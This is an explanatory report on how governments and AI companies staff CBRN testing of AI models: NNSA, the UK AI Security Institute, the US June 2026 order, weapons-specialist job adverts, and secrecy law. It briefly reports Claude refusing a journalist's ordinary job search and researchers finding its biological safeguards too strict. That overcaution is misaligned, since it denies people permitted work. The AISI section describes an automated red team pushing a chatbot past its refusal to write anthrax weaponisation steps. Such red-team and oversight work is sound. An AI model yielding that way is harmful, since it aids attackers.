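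The president's instruction covered the Energy Department, which includes NNSA, as well as the Pentagon. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 staff, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

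Read literally, a ban on using a company's technology also bans testing it, so NNSA's staff couldn't run the company's models to look for nuclear risks. The published instructions don't seem to have made an exception for safety work, though it would be odd for a government that worried a company's AI was a security risk to stop its own weapons experts from examining it.

In August a judge in Northern California found that the Pentagon's label was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September a federal appeals court upheld the label (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The Energy Department's review came from the president's instruction to all agencies, so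 the rulings on the label don't show whether the testing continued. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether it did.

Anthropic runs the classifier itself, so it can keep operating without NNSA, but it will become less useful if nobody updates it. The published tests covered Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic has since released several generations of more capable models. A stronger model might help with steps that NNSA's staff saw no reason to list in 2025. The published description also covers only nuclear weapons. It does not cover radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and were the one field in which Amazon's large study later found material uplift.

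In June, NNSA opened a cloud service with Amazon Web Services, the first with agency-wide authorisation to process Secret Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). The agency intends it for engineering, simulation and scientific research, and the announcement doesn't mention testing commercial models. But experts who want to compare a chatbot's answers with real warhead data need a system that may lawfully hold both, and NNSA now has one that connects its laboratories.

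### Weapons inspectors on the staff in London

The British government hired specialists into a testing institute, the AI Security Institute (AISI), where they work with people who understand AI models. AISI has about 100 employees, including weapons inspectors, public health researchers and codebreakers, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It recruits from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director when the newspaper visited in May, had been the top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

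During that visit, four of AISI's staff got a chatbot to write instructions for making anthrax into a weapon. It refused at first but complied after an automated system sent it thousands of prompts. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, is a computer scientist, so someone with a biodefence background would need to judge whether the recipe would work. The New York Times calls the instructions detailed but doesn't say who checked them.

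An institute with both kinds of specialist can settle that question in an afternoon. If the biologist says that the recipe would fail at the third step, the red team can ask the model about that step. Under the NNSA arrangement, Anthropic's engineers could not act on that kind of remark until the expert had turned it into an indicator fit for release.

AISI reports weaknesses to the company that made the model. The company tries to fix them and tells AISI what it has done, Davies said. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 over fears that it could exploit flaws in computer networks, AISI was the only non-American government body with access to test it.

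### British security clearance

The UK government vets its staff at several levels. An official's level depends on what they can access in their job, so two people in the same team may have different clearances.

| Level | What the check adds | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Identity, right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions | Ordinary government work; strictly a check before employment and not a clearance |
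| Counter-Terrorist Check | A search of security service records | Posts close to public figures or vulnerable sites, or with access to material that terrorists would value |
| Security Check | Credit and financial records | Regular access to Secret information, and occasional supervised access to Top Secret |
| Developed Vetting | A long personal interview, referees and a close look at finances | Regular access to Top Secret information |

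The Counter-Terrorist Check suits a chemical or biological red team because it is partly meant for posts whose holders handle information that would be valuable to a terrorist, whether or not a government owns it. Such a team may produce unclassified files of published science that a model has collected and an expert has corrected. Vetting only for access to state secrets would not cover the people who read those files.

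But it doesn't give access to Secret documents. A specialist who writes threat models from intelligence about what particular groups are attempting would normally need a Security Check, and one who works with the most sensitive reports would need Developed Vetting. AISI works with Britain's national security agencies to identify new threats, so some of its staff presumably hold these higher clearances.

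Higher clearances take longer, sometimes many months, and applicants usually need to have lived in the UK for several years. The residency requirement could exclude some very good candidates, since international inspectorates recruit worldwide and many of their veterans have spent their careers abroad. A red team can get round this by giving a foreign inspector only unclassified work, but then it can't show her the intelligence she would be best at interpreting.

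### Pay, independence and private research

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. Many have given up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, and some call the job a government "tour of duty". The limit probably matters more for machine-learning engineers than for weapons specialists. Few government scientists or retired inspectors ever earned £145,000, so AISI may offer them a pay rise. But the limit matters for them too if AI companies are bidding for the same people.

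Money can also affect independence. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded the institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale removed a plain conflict of interest at considerable cost to him. Staff may still feel a milder conflict if they hope to work for a company they are testing. Contractors have a similar problem, although AISI's budget, unlike Gryphon's fees, doesn't come from the developer.

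Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But AISI has no regulatory power, so it can test their models only if they agree to give it access. It also doesn't receive information about how companies create and train their top models. A developer that disliked its findings could presumably refuse access to the next model.

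The institute publishes some of its research but shares a lot of it only with certain companies and government agencies. Deciding what to publish is easier for hacking than for weapons. AISI can report that models now complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours, because attackers learn little from that result. But if a report on biological weapons named the steps on which a model helped most, an attacker would know what to ask about.

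Readers therefore have to trust much of what they are told. The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot that wrote the anthrax instructions. This protected the public while the company worked on the problem, but it also prevents customers from avoiding the product and outside scientists from repeating the test. AISI could publish the name once the company has fixed the weakness, as security researchers usually do with software bugs. This would add little risk and would give companies a reason to hurry.

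### The American testing centre and the June 2026 order

CAISSI, the closest American counterpart to AISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That ratio puts AISI's budget at around $80 million a year. The £360 million that the British government has committed to AISI appears to cover several years, so comparing it with CAISSI's annual $10 million, as news reports sometimes do, would greatly overstate the gap.

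The government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre then stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

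Critics told ABC News that politicians might alter or mute findings on subjects such as biological weapons. Others thought closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and without public reports outsiders would find it hard to notice political interference with the findings. AISI also keeps individual weapons findings private, but it publishes enough for readers to judge its competence.

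Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the largest recent change in American policy, and it gives CAISI no role by name. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no compulsory licensing.

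The classified process measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology would not qualify. The order doesn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it assigns no task by name to the Energy Department or NNSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, and the attacks in question are on computer systems.

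In practice the gap may be smaller than the text suggests. The best general models tend to be good at many things, so a model that could help with a weapon would often pass the hacking threshold too. The order also doesn't stop the government from asking NNSA or a defence laboratory to examine a model once it has it. But 30 days is short. NNSA's staff tested Claude for a year before they and Anthropic began work on safeguards, and specialists who first hear of a model when the 30 days begin would have time for little more than a list of prepared questions.

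The order makes access subject to appropriate rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, because government testers can be a risk to the developer. An AI company that lets officials handle an unreleased model has good reason to ask who they are and what they could copy, just as NNSA would ask about the company's engineers.

By late August the NSA had a leading role in the voluntary programme. Its deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Without their names, the public can't tell whether a newly released model has been through the process.

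The programme also has no outside reviewer. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and experience with classified work, and they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would judge. An extra assessor would add time and expense, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon under contract.

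The same idea would suit the nuclear classifier, whose labels only NNSA could check. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's warhead work. If one of them helped write the risk indicators, the other could test the classifier against its own secret examples and would need to tell Anthropic only the score.

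## Hiring weapons specialists in-house: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all advertised for in-house weapons specialists. An engineer who is unsure about a model's answer can ask a specialist on staff directly, without waiting for an agency to decide what it may release. The advertisements are the best public evidence of what the work involves, but they describe the candidates a company hopes to find, and it may hire someone quite different.

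The jobs differ more than one would expect from their titles. Some specialists would test models before release, others would write the rules on what a model may discuss, and others would read what users type.

### Anthropic's chemical weapons post

Anthropic's search for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives became widely known in March 2026, when the BBC reported on it. The post had been open since at least January, when *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) described it. Anthropic advertised it again on 28 April. The company may have wanted to hire more than one person, or it may have struggled to fill the post.

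Besides policy work, Anthropic expects whoever takes the job to design tests of its models and read users' traffic for signs of misuse. It wants a doctorate in chemistry or a related field, and knowledge of how explosives could spread radioactive material in a "dirty bomb". The formal minimum is a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, so a bomb disposal officer without a doctorate could apply.

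An employee who combines these tasks sees what people ask a chatbot in real conversations and can correct a threat model that focuses on the wrong danger. But combining them also means that one person knows the company's worst-case scenarios, tests and blind spots.

### The analysts who read users' conversations

In July Anthropic advertised two posts for enforcement analysts, who mainly read conversations between users and Claude. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), the analyst must decide quickly whether a user is doing harmless research or making a credible attempt at harm. The analyst also investigates suspected violations, improves the automatic systems that find them and takes on-call shifts. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) describes nearly the same job for chemists.

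These are presumably the people who review what the nuclear classifier flags. Most of it is likely to be harmless, so they mainly need to be skilled at noticing the harmful cases.

Anthropic prefers expertise in weapons defence or non-proliferation for both posts but doesn't require it. It does require a degree or professional experience in a nuclear or physics-related field, and experience of content moderation or similar work on a large platform. A moderator with a physics degree would qualify. Read strictly, these terms exclude most weapons specialists, since someone who inspected reactors for twenty years, for example, has probably never moderated a social network. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification.

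A good moderator can recognise a student who is worried about the news. It is harder to judge a user who asks a series of dull technical questions, because only a specialist would see where they lead. Anthropic may pass such cases to other staff. Its *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* finds and disrupts misuse, and for that post the company does look for deep expertise in chemical defence or biodefence.

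Specialists can also help a company block less, because a company that can't tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology has to block both or neither. When Konrad asked Claude to look for similar jobs at other AI start-ups, it refused until he narrowed the search. Researchers complained in 2026 that the biological safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful model were too strict, and the company loosened them in August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*.

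Anthropic's hiring has since spread beyond CBRN. In late August it advertised for someone to design its rules on conventional weapons (Anthropic, *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons*, 2026).

### OpenAI separates the engineers from the specialists

Anthropic's policy manager does several jobs that OpenAI divides among several people. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* builds tests of what models can do, which involves assembling the questions, writing the marking schemes, and advising on the score at which a result should count as dangerous. The researcher also has to keep old tests useful, since a test that every model passes no longer provides much information.

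OpenAI makes the researcher responsible for the tests' scientific validity. It asks applicants for skill in machine-learning engineering or a similar technical field, but not for experience with weapons, biology or chemistry. It also wants a "red-teaming mindset", which an applicant could have developed through computer hacking.

OpenAI asks for weapons experience in a different post on a different team, the *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, for which it wants at least eight years of technical CBRN work. The specialist shapes the questions for biological red-teaming, looks for outside experts, judges the quality of red-team reports and briefly summarizes the risk they show. The specialist also runs OpenAI's biology bounty.

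This division of work makes sense if the two people talk to each other. An engineer can build a test that runs thousands of times without failing but still marks a plausible wrong answer as correct. OpenAI expects the specialist to work with Preparedness, the researcher's team, but the advertisement for the researcher doesn't require a specialist to approve a marking scheme before the company relies on it.

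OpenAI has advertised several related posts. The *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* designs and oversees all the safeguards against misuse in these fields. The *Model Policy Manager* writes rules for how the models should behave, including where legitimate science ends and help with misuse begins. The *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* writes rules for what customers may do with the products. The two sets of rules can differ, because a vaccine company might deserve answers that the model should refuse to give a stranger.

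### Google DeepMind's chemist and nuclear experts

Google DeepMind's specialists mainly test models. The chemist on a 12-month contract poses as an attacker and tries to get a model to help with chemical warfare agents. Google DeepMind requires a doctorate in synthetic organic chemistry, at least two years of further research or the equivalent, and a strong publication record. It will consider classified or internal reports instead of publications from candidates with national security jobs. This is sensible, but such a candidate may be unable to show DeepMind her best work, so the company would have to rely on what her former colleagues are free to say about it.

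By October, DeepMind was also recruiting physicists and nuclear engineers. Wilkins (2026), in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists*, reports that applicants need a doctorate or equivalent practical experience, a history of work with a US government laboratory, and familiarity with policy on subjects such as arms control or the upkeep of the nuclear stockpile. Those hired would test whether models could help with the spread of nuclear weapons, including thermonuclear ones.

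DeepMind wants this work to be "demonstrably unclassified and non-export controlled". Under the law on Restricted Data, a company that wrote a good enough test question about warheads could create a secret it wasn't allowed to hold. To avoid this, DeepMind tests the model on "dual use science proxies", open scientific subjects that require similar knowledge. One example is radiation hydrodynamics, the study of how intense radiation heats and moves matter. Weapons designers use it, as do astronomers who study stars and physicists who try to produce fusion energy with lasers. This is probably why DeepMind would like candidates who have worked at large laser facilities.

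The proxies are meant to be a harmless nuclear equivalent of Los Alamos' biology experiment, and they share its weakness. Someone has to judge whether a model that does well on questions about stars would also do well on questions about warheads. A former warhead designer could best judge this, but may not be allowed to explain the answer. DeepMind also can't prove by itself that a question contains no secrets, because the government decides what is secret.

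### What the companies pay for

The salaries below exclude shares and bonuses. OpenAI offers shares with both of its posts. DeepMind offers the nuclear experts a 15% bonus, and the chemist a bonus and shares.

| Post | Main work | Experience | Yearly salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives | Policy, tests and reading conversations | Doctorate and at least 5–8 years in weapons or explosives defence | $245,000–285,000 |
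| Anthropic, enforcement analysts | Reading conversations | Relevant degree or work, and content moderation | $245,000–285,000 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical risk researcher | Building tests | Machine-learning engineering or similar | $310,000–460,000 |
| OpenAI, biosafety red-teaming specialist | Running tests and the bounty | At least 8 years of technical CBRN work | $158,400–320,000 |
| Google DeepMind, chemist | Tests | Doctorate and at least 2 years of further research | $166,000–244,000 |
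| Google DeepMind, nuclear experts | Tests | Doctorate or equivalent, and work with a US government laboratory | $174,000–252,000 |

Versions of OpenAI's advertisement for the researcher differ. In July, Axios reported a salary range of $295,000 to $445,000. Konrad found a salary of at least $460,000 for the research lead.

The highest salaries are for engineering roles. OpenAI's researcher, who needs no weapons experience, starts at $310,000, while the specialist with eight years of weapons experience can earn at most $320,000. Anthropic pays the same for experience moderating a large platform as for a doctorate and several years in chemical weapons defence. It offers more, $300,000 to $320,000, to a software engineer who builds tools for its investigators.

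AI companies don't pay chemical weapons experts more than software engineers, even though the experts are much rarer, because the companies have spent years outbidding each other for engineers, while until recently hardly anyone was competing to hire people who understand nerve agents.

### No clearance required

The Anthropic and OpenAI posts in the table don't require a security clearance, and neither does DeepMind's chemist post. Wilkins doesn't mention a clearance requirement for the nuclear experts.

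The companies have little choice, because the US government grants clearances for government work and a private company can't order one as it would a background check. Even a specialist who arrived with a clearance couldn't discuss classified information on the company's ordinary computers. Anthropic also offers to sponsor visas for its weapons posts, so it is willing to consider foreigners, who normally can't hold a full US clearance.

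Anthropic lists a Top Secret clearance as an advantage for the software engineer who builds its investigators' tools but, oddly, not for the people who judge questions about nuclear weapons. The engineer's job involves information about hackers and other threats, some of it from outside partners, and a clearance might make some conversations with officials easier.

OpenAI restricts the researcher's post to "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The restriction comes from American export law, which can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreigner in San Francisco as sending it abroad. It doesn't test whether a person can keep a secret, since any American citizen meets it and a British weapons inspector with thirty years' service does not.

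### Who has taken the jobs

None of the three companies seems to have announced who filled these posts. Anthropic was advertising the same post six weeks after Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) appeared on 17 March, although the headline suggests the company had already found its expert. Konrad writes that the AI companies already employ former government agents and counter-terrorism experts, but names none. OpenAI reportedly hired people from the CIA for a different job, protecting the company from foreign spies.

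The advertisements show where the companies are looking for specialists, but not whether they hired anyone from those places. Anthropic mentions national laboratories, defence contractors and the international inspectorates, while DeepMind wants people who have worked with US government laboratories.

The companies have good reasons to keep quiet about these specialists. A person known to have both weapons expertise and an AI company's list of its models' weaknesses would interest a foreign intelligence service. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the chemist who tests a Google model has ever worked on chemical weapons defence. A company could solve most of this problem by publishing its team's backgrounds without names, for instance "two former international inspectors and a chemist from a defence laboratory".

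### The dispute over the advertisements

Speaking to the BBC in March, the technology researcher Stephanie Hare asked whether AI systems should handle information about such weapons at all, and noted that no treaty covers this work. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans chemical weapons, and its inspectors check chemicals and the plants that make or use them. They don't inspect what a company's staff ask a chatbot or the threat models the company keeps.

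An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in July that people who understand these harms must stress-test the company's systems before a model goes live. The spokesperson added that the alarming job titles are deliberate, because naming the exact harm attracts the right candidates.

Anthropic has the better argument on Hare's main question as far as the models themselves are concerned. A chatbot trained on a large part of the internet has already been trained on a good deal of chemistry, whether or not the company employs a chemist. A developer that tried to leave dangerous material out of the training would still need somebody who could recognise it. Semafor wrote that the policy manager would help train Claude, which may have made the job sound like teaching a chatbot about bombs. The advertisement is for someone to test the model, set limits on it and detect misuse.

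Hare's worry applies better to the specialist's own files. The policy manager has to write threat models that trace an attack from the ingredients to the finished weapon. A private company then holds new and dangerous documents, and no treaty inspector or government security officer has a right to check how it stores them.

Anthropic's reply also describes only part of its hiring. It covers stress-testing before release, but the enforcement analysts, whose job advertisements prompted the Axios article, work mostly after release, on conversations with real users. The company has reason to employ both kinds of staff, since testing before release misses some problems. But someone who read only the reply wouldn't learn that a physicist may read a user's conversation about uranium, even if the user thought it was private.

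Another objection is that the companies are supervising themselves. *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment*, published by The Next Web, points out that the firms building the most dangerous capabilities are also deciding how to contain them. It notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after hostile states.

Hiring better specialists doesn't remove this problem, because executives make the decisions and specialists only advise them. DeepMind's chemist briefs the people who choose whether to release a model, and OpenAI's red-teaming specialist recommends next steps. None of the advertisements gives a specialist the power to stop a release. DeepMind's 12-month contract further weakens the chemist's position. A scientist who believes a model isn't safe to launch may have to say so a few weeks before the company decides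 whether to keep her. A longer contract would be an inexpensive improvement, as would requiring executives to record their reasons when they overrule a specialist.

Konrad asked why the companies were advertising now. Part of the reason is that they have become less sure of their models and need people who can find out whether those models could help someone make a weapon. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites an international safety report which found that several leading developers had recently added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

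### Did the companies take the government's experts?

In July, Axios concluded from a set of job openings and their salaries that talent was flocking to the private sector instead of government. The openings show that companies want specialists, but those they hire might come from universities, consultancies or a government office that has closed.

The pay gap between AI companies and government varies widely by job. The main US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and AISI's ceiling of £145,000 is similar. Anthropic's weapons posts start at $245,000, so even a very senior federal scientist would get a large pay rise. DeepMind's chemist post starts at $166,000 on a 12-month contract, so the same scientist might take a pay cut as well as give up a permanent job. Many nuclear weapons scientists aren't on the federal scale, because contractors run the national laboratories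 and set salaries themselves.

The best evidence on why specialists left concerns the White House. Former officials told The Washington Post that it had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of the Biden administration. They said the team shrank rapidly through cuts and reorganisations after President Trump returned to office in 2025, and that at times nobody there worked solely on the subject. The White House removed all staff from its pandemic office and shut a health security unit at the National Security Council. It revived the pandemic office in spring 2026, when Ebola was spreading in Africa. Reorganisations also broke up the parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats.

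The government's closure of the offices is strong evidence that cuts pushed the specialists out, because an employer that loses people to better pay tries to replace them. The evidence is strong even though the former officials spoke anonymously and may have resented what happened. When the Post asked about the staffing changes, a White House official didn't address the questions, but said the administration had been developing policy for more than a year and called a Biden-era policy inadequate despite the number of people who had worked on it.

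Some officials may still have left for better salaries at the companies before they could be dismissed. The companies were recruiting before the cuts; DeepMind had advertised for a biosecurity scientist by January 2025, according to Konrad. A count of where the 30 went would do much to settle the question, but nobody seems to have published one. There is even less evidence about chemical and nuclear specialists.

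The two groups also overlap less than the headlines suggest. The White House team coordinated agencies and advised senior officials, while most of the company posts are for people who can assess chemical procedures or nuclear physics. A former White House biosecurity official would suit OpenAI's policy posts better than its laboratory-focused red team.

The Next Web also reports that fewer than one in a hundred people with AI doctorates go into government, and concludes that the expertise is in the companies. This is true of expertise in AI but not in nuclear weapons design, because nearly all weapons designers still work for the government or its laboratories.

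Company salaries may matter more when the government tries to hire again. By August 2026 the White House was working to strengthen its defences against biological attack, and it will want some of the specialists Anthropic and OpenAI are advertising for. Those whose government offices closed in 2025 have that closure, as well as pay, as a reason to prefer a company.

The government still has some expertise. OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts at a meeting on biological defence in July 2025, months after the cuts began. But Herzog and colleagues argue that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments and international organisations can respond, and a company's warning is of little use unless an official can understand it and act. With its own team gone, the White House relied on a changing handful of people that included a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees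 with little expertise in the field and a junior fellow who had no security clearance. The fellow could not lawfully have checked what a company's specialists had found against a classified report on which groups were seeking biological weapons.

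## What former weapons workers may tell a new employer

Specialists who leave a weapons laboratory for an AI company usually lose their clearance, but they must still keep the laboratory's secrets from their new colleagues. How much they may say depends on where they worked, and several sets of rules can apply to the same person.

| Rules | Whom they bind | What they cover | When they end |
|---|---|---|---|
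| US secrecy agreement | Anyone who has had access to classified information | Classified information | When the government declassifies it |
| US law on Restricted Data | Anyone, with or without a clearance | Nuclear weapons and the materials for them | When the Energy Department declassifies it |
| UK Official Secrets Act 1989 | Current and former officials and contractors | For most people, damaging disclosures about defence and a few other subjects | No time limit |
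| Chemical weapons inspectors' rules | Current and former staff of the inspectorate | Unpublished information learned through the job | The signed agreement ends after five years, but the duty has no end |
| Export controls | Anyone who shares controlled technical knowledge with foreigners | Listed technology, including much that is unclassified | Mostly when the knowledge is lawfully published |

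### The American secrecy agreement

Before seeing classified information, American officials and contractors sign an agreement never to disclose it to an unauthorised person. According to the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* from ISOO, the office that oversees government secrecy, the duties continue "at all times thereafter" because a leak does the same damage whether or not the leaker still has a clearance. A signer is liable only if she knew, or should have known, that the information was classified. She can ask the government to declassify a particular fact.

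If a former weapons worker breaks her secrecy agreement, the government can ask a court to silence her, sue for damages or claim what she earned from the breach. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government can claim those earnings even if no secret was revealed. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review, but he published a book on its work in South Vietnam without submitting it. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained nothing classified. Snepp still lost his profits from the book, for which he had already received about $60,000 in advances.

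The majority reasoned that a former agent who relies on his own judgement may reveal something that the agency, which knows more, would have recognised as harmful. Three justices dissented, arguing that Snepp had kept every secret the agreement was meant to protect and that no law authorised the penalty. The penalty looks harsh, but the majority's point about judgement applies well to red-teaming. A chemist who worked on one part of a programme may not know that an ordinary fact from her own laboratory supplies the missing part of another laboratory's secret.

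Taking the profits also meant the government did not have to prove in court that anything was secret. A former CIA director had explained that criminal trials could force the government to confirm leaked information in public, or even reveal more.

Several agencies require former staff to submit their writing for review before publication. Five former officials challenged this system and lost. Judge Niemeyer (2021), in *Edgar v. Haines*, compared it to a funnel, with authors submitting everything that might contain a secret and reviewers removing only what does. In May 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*.

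These rules were written for authors and are a poor fit for a tester's private scores. The Defense Department reviews official information "intended for public release", and a confidential spreadsheet for an AI company isn't intended for release. The tester may therefore have no duty to submit her scores, and perhaps no office expects them, but she still breaches her agreement if one of them reveals a secret.

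### Restricted Data and the H-bomb article

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has removed from the category. Unlike some other American secrets, Restricted Data never expires on a set date.

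The regulations also list subjects that officials should presume to be open, such as basic physics and chemistry, civilian power reactors and the general effects of nuclear weapons. Officials should presume that detailed weapon designs are secret, as well as the behaviour of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion if the knowledge is useful mainly for weapons. Google DeepMind's stand-in questions about extreme physics come close to the subjects presumed secret.

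In 1979 the government tried to enforce this law against people who had never held a clearance. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish the journalist Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship* traces the dispute to the editor's decision to ask the Energy Department to check the technical parts of a draft. The department asked him not to publish, and the government went to court. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, explained that the government did not have to prove a leak, only that the article contained Restricted Data and that the magazine would publish it with the knowledge the law required.

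In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article on 9 March. He later issued a longer injunction, reasoning that wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (*U.S. v. The Progressive*). The magazine replied that the article's key concepts were already public. The government gave up after other newspapers printed the secret information, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The article appeared in November, and the case never produced a final ruling on whether the law can silence someone who worked out a secret alone.

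The editor had in effect asked the Energy Department to check the article's accuracy. He would have published it if the department had not responded. By suing, the department publicly revealed that something in the article was correct.

The Energy Department can classify information that a private person produced without a government contract, but only the secretary or deputy secretary can make that decision, in writing, and the department must announce it publicly. The law is therefore less strict about private discoveries than the phrase "born classified" suggests. It is unclear how this procedure would apply to a chatbot that writes thousands of paragraphs about nuclear physics in an hour. But a former warhead designer who reads one of those paragraphs clearly must not comment on whether it is right.

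### British officials and international inspectors

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for current or former officials and government contractors to make damaging disclosures about defence, including weapons and weapons research. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act applies to them whether or not they have signed it. The accused can argue that she had no reason to expect damage, but not that the disclosure was in the public interest. For former members of the intelligence services, prosecutors don't have to show damage.

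The Act gives AISI an advantage over companies. A former official may lawfully disclose information to a serving official who needs it for official duties. A retired chemist from Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, could therefore tell a civil servant at AISI why a model's answer was wrong. She would need official authorisation to tell an engineer at a company the same thing. AISI would still have to restrict her explanation to staff with the right clearance.

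Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body, sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The annex also forbids staff to disclose confidential information after they leave, and it sets no end date. An inspector who left in 2020 therefore still can't share that information with an AI company, even if her secrecy agreement has expired. Under the OPCW staff regulations, staff also may not "at any time" use unpublished information from their position for private advantage, or publish anything based on it without written approval.

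A salary is a private advantage, so a former inspector who is paid for what she saw inside particular factories is selling information she promised to protect. A company can instead pay for her skill at noticing when a factory's layout doesn't match its stated purpose, which she can use on an invented factory without revealing protected information.

The two can be hard to tell apart. OPCW (2017) policy defines information broadly enough to include indirect knowledge, anything an inspector learns just by being on site, and even false information. Much of this information belongs to ordinary chemical companies, whose process diagrams and customer lists would interest a competitor more than a terrorist.

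### Foreign colleagues and export controls

Unclassified knowledge can also be restricted. The American export rules behind OpenAI's restriction to "U.S. persons" can apply even when someone talks to a foreign colleague or shares a screen with one.

J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for breaking the rules. He had let graduate students from China and Iran work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year sentence. The students worked in his own laboratory, much as a foreign engineer might work beside a weapons specialist at an AI company.

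Published information is mostly exempt from export controls, so a former defence chemist can usually explain the contents of a textbook to anyone. But if her correction to a chatbot's answer includes unpublished information about a controlled process, she may need a licence before she shares it with a French colleague at the next desk or sends it from California to Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

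A company can apply for licences, limit the team to people whom the rules don't count as foreign, or keep controlled subjects out of the tests. DeepMind takes the third approach by insisting on material that is "non-export controlled". That approach makes the most sense for a company with an international staff. Official review can help identify controlled material, since the Defense Department's reviewers look for export-controlled as well as classified information.

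### What a tick gives away

Suppose a chemist spent ten years at a defence laboratory and now marks a chatbot's answers for an AI company. One answer is about why the laboratory abandoned a protective coating. Four explanations fit the public record, and an outsider has no reason to prefer any of them. The chatbot gives one of the four, and the chemist marks it correct. She has volunteered nothing, but anyone who sees her mark and knows her background now knows which explanation is right.

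Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of four options takes two such questions, so the tick gives 2 bits. A hundred such ticks give up to 200 bits, but often fewer, because some facts can be predicted from others and outsiders usually have some idea of the answers already.

Two hundred bits would fit into 25 letters of ordinary computer text. They are valuable because they rule out alternatives. Ten questions with four options each have 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers, and ticking the correct option for each question leaves only one. That could save years for someone who would otherwise have had to try the combinations in a laboratory.

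A cross reveals less than a tick because it rules out only one of the four options, which gives away about 0.4 bits of information. But red teams ask the same question repeatedly, as Gryphon did, and a chatbot may give a different answer each time. If the chemist ends up putting crosses against A, B and D, she has revealed that the answer is C.

A former weapons worker can still give information away by leaving sensitive answers unmarked. If she marks 90 answers and skips ten, the company learns ten subjects on which she probably knows a secret.

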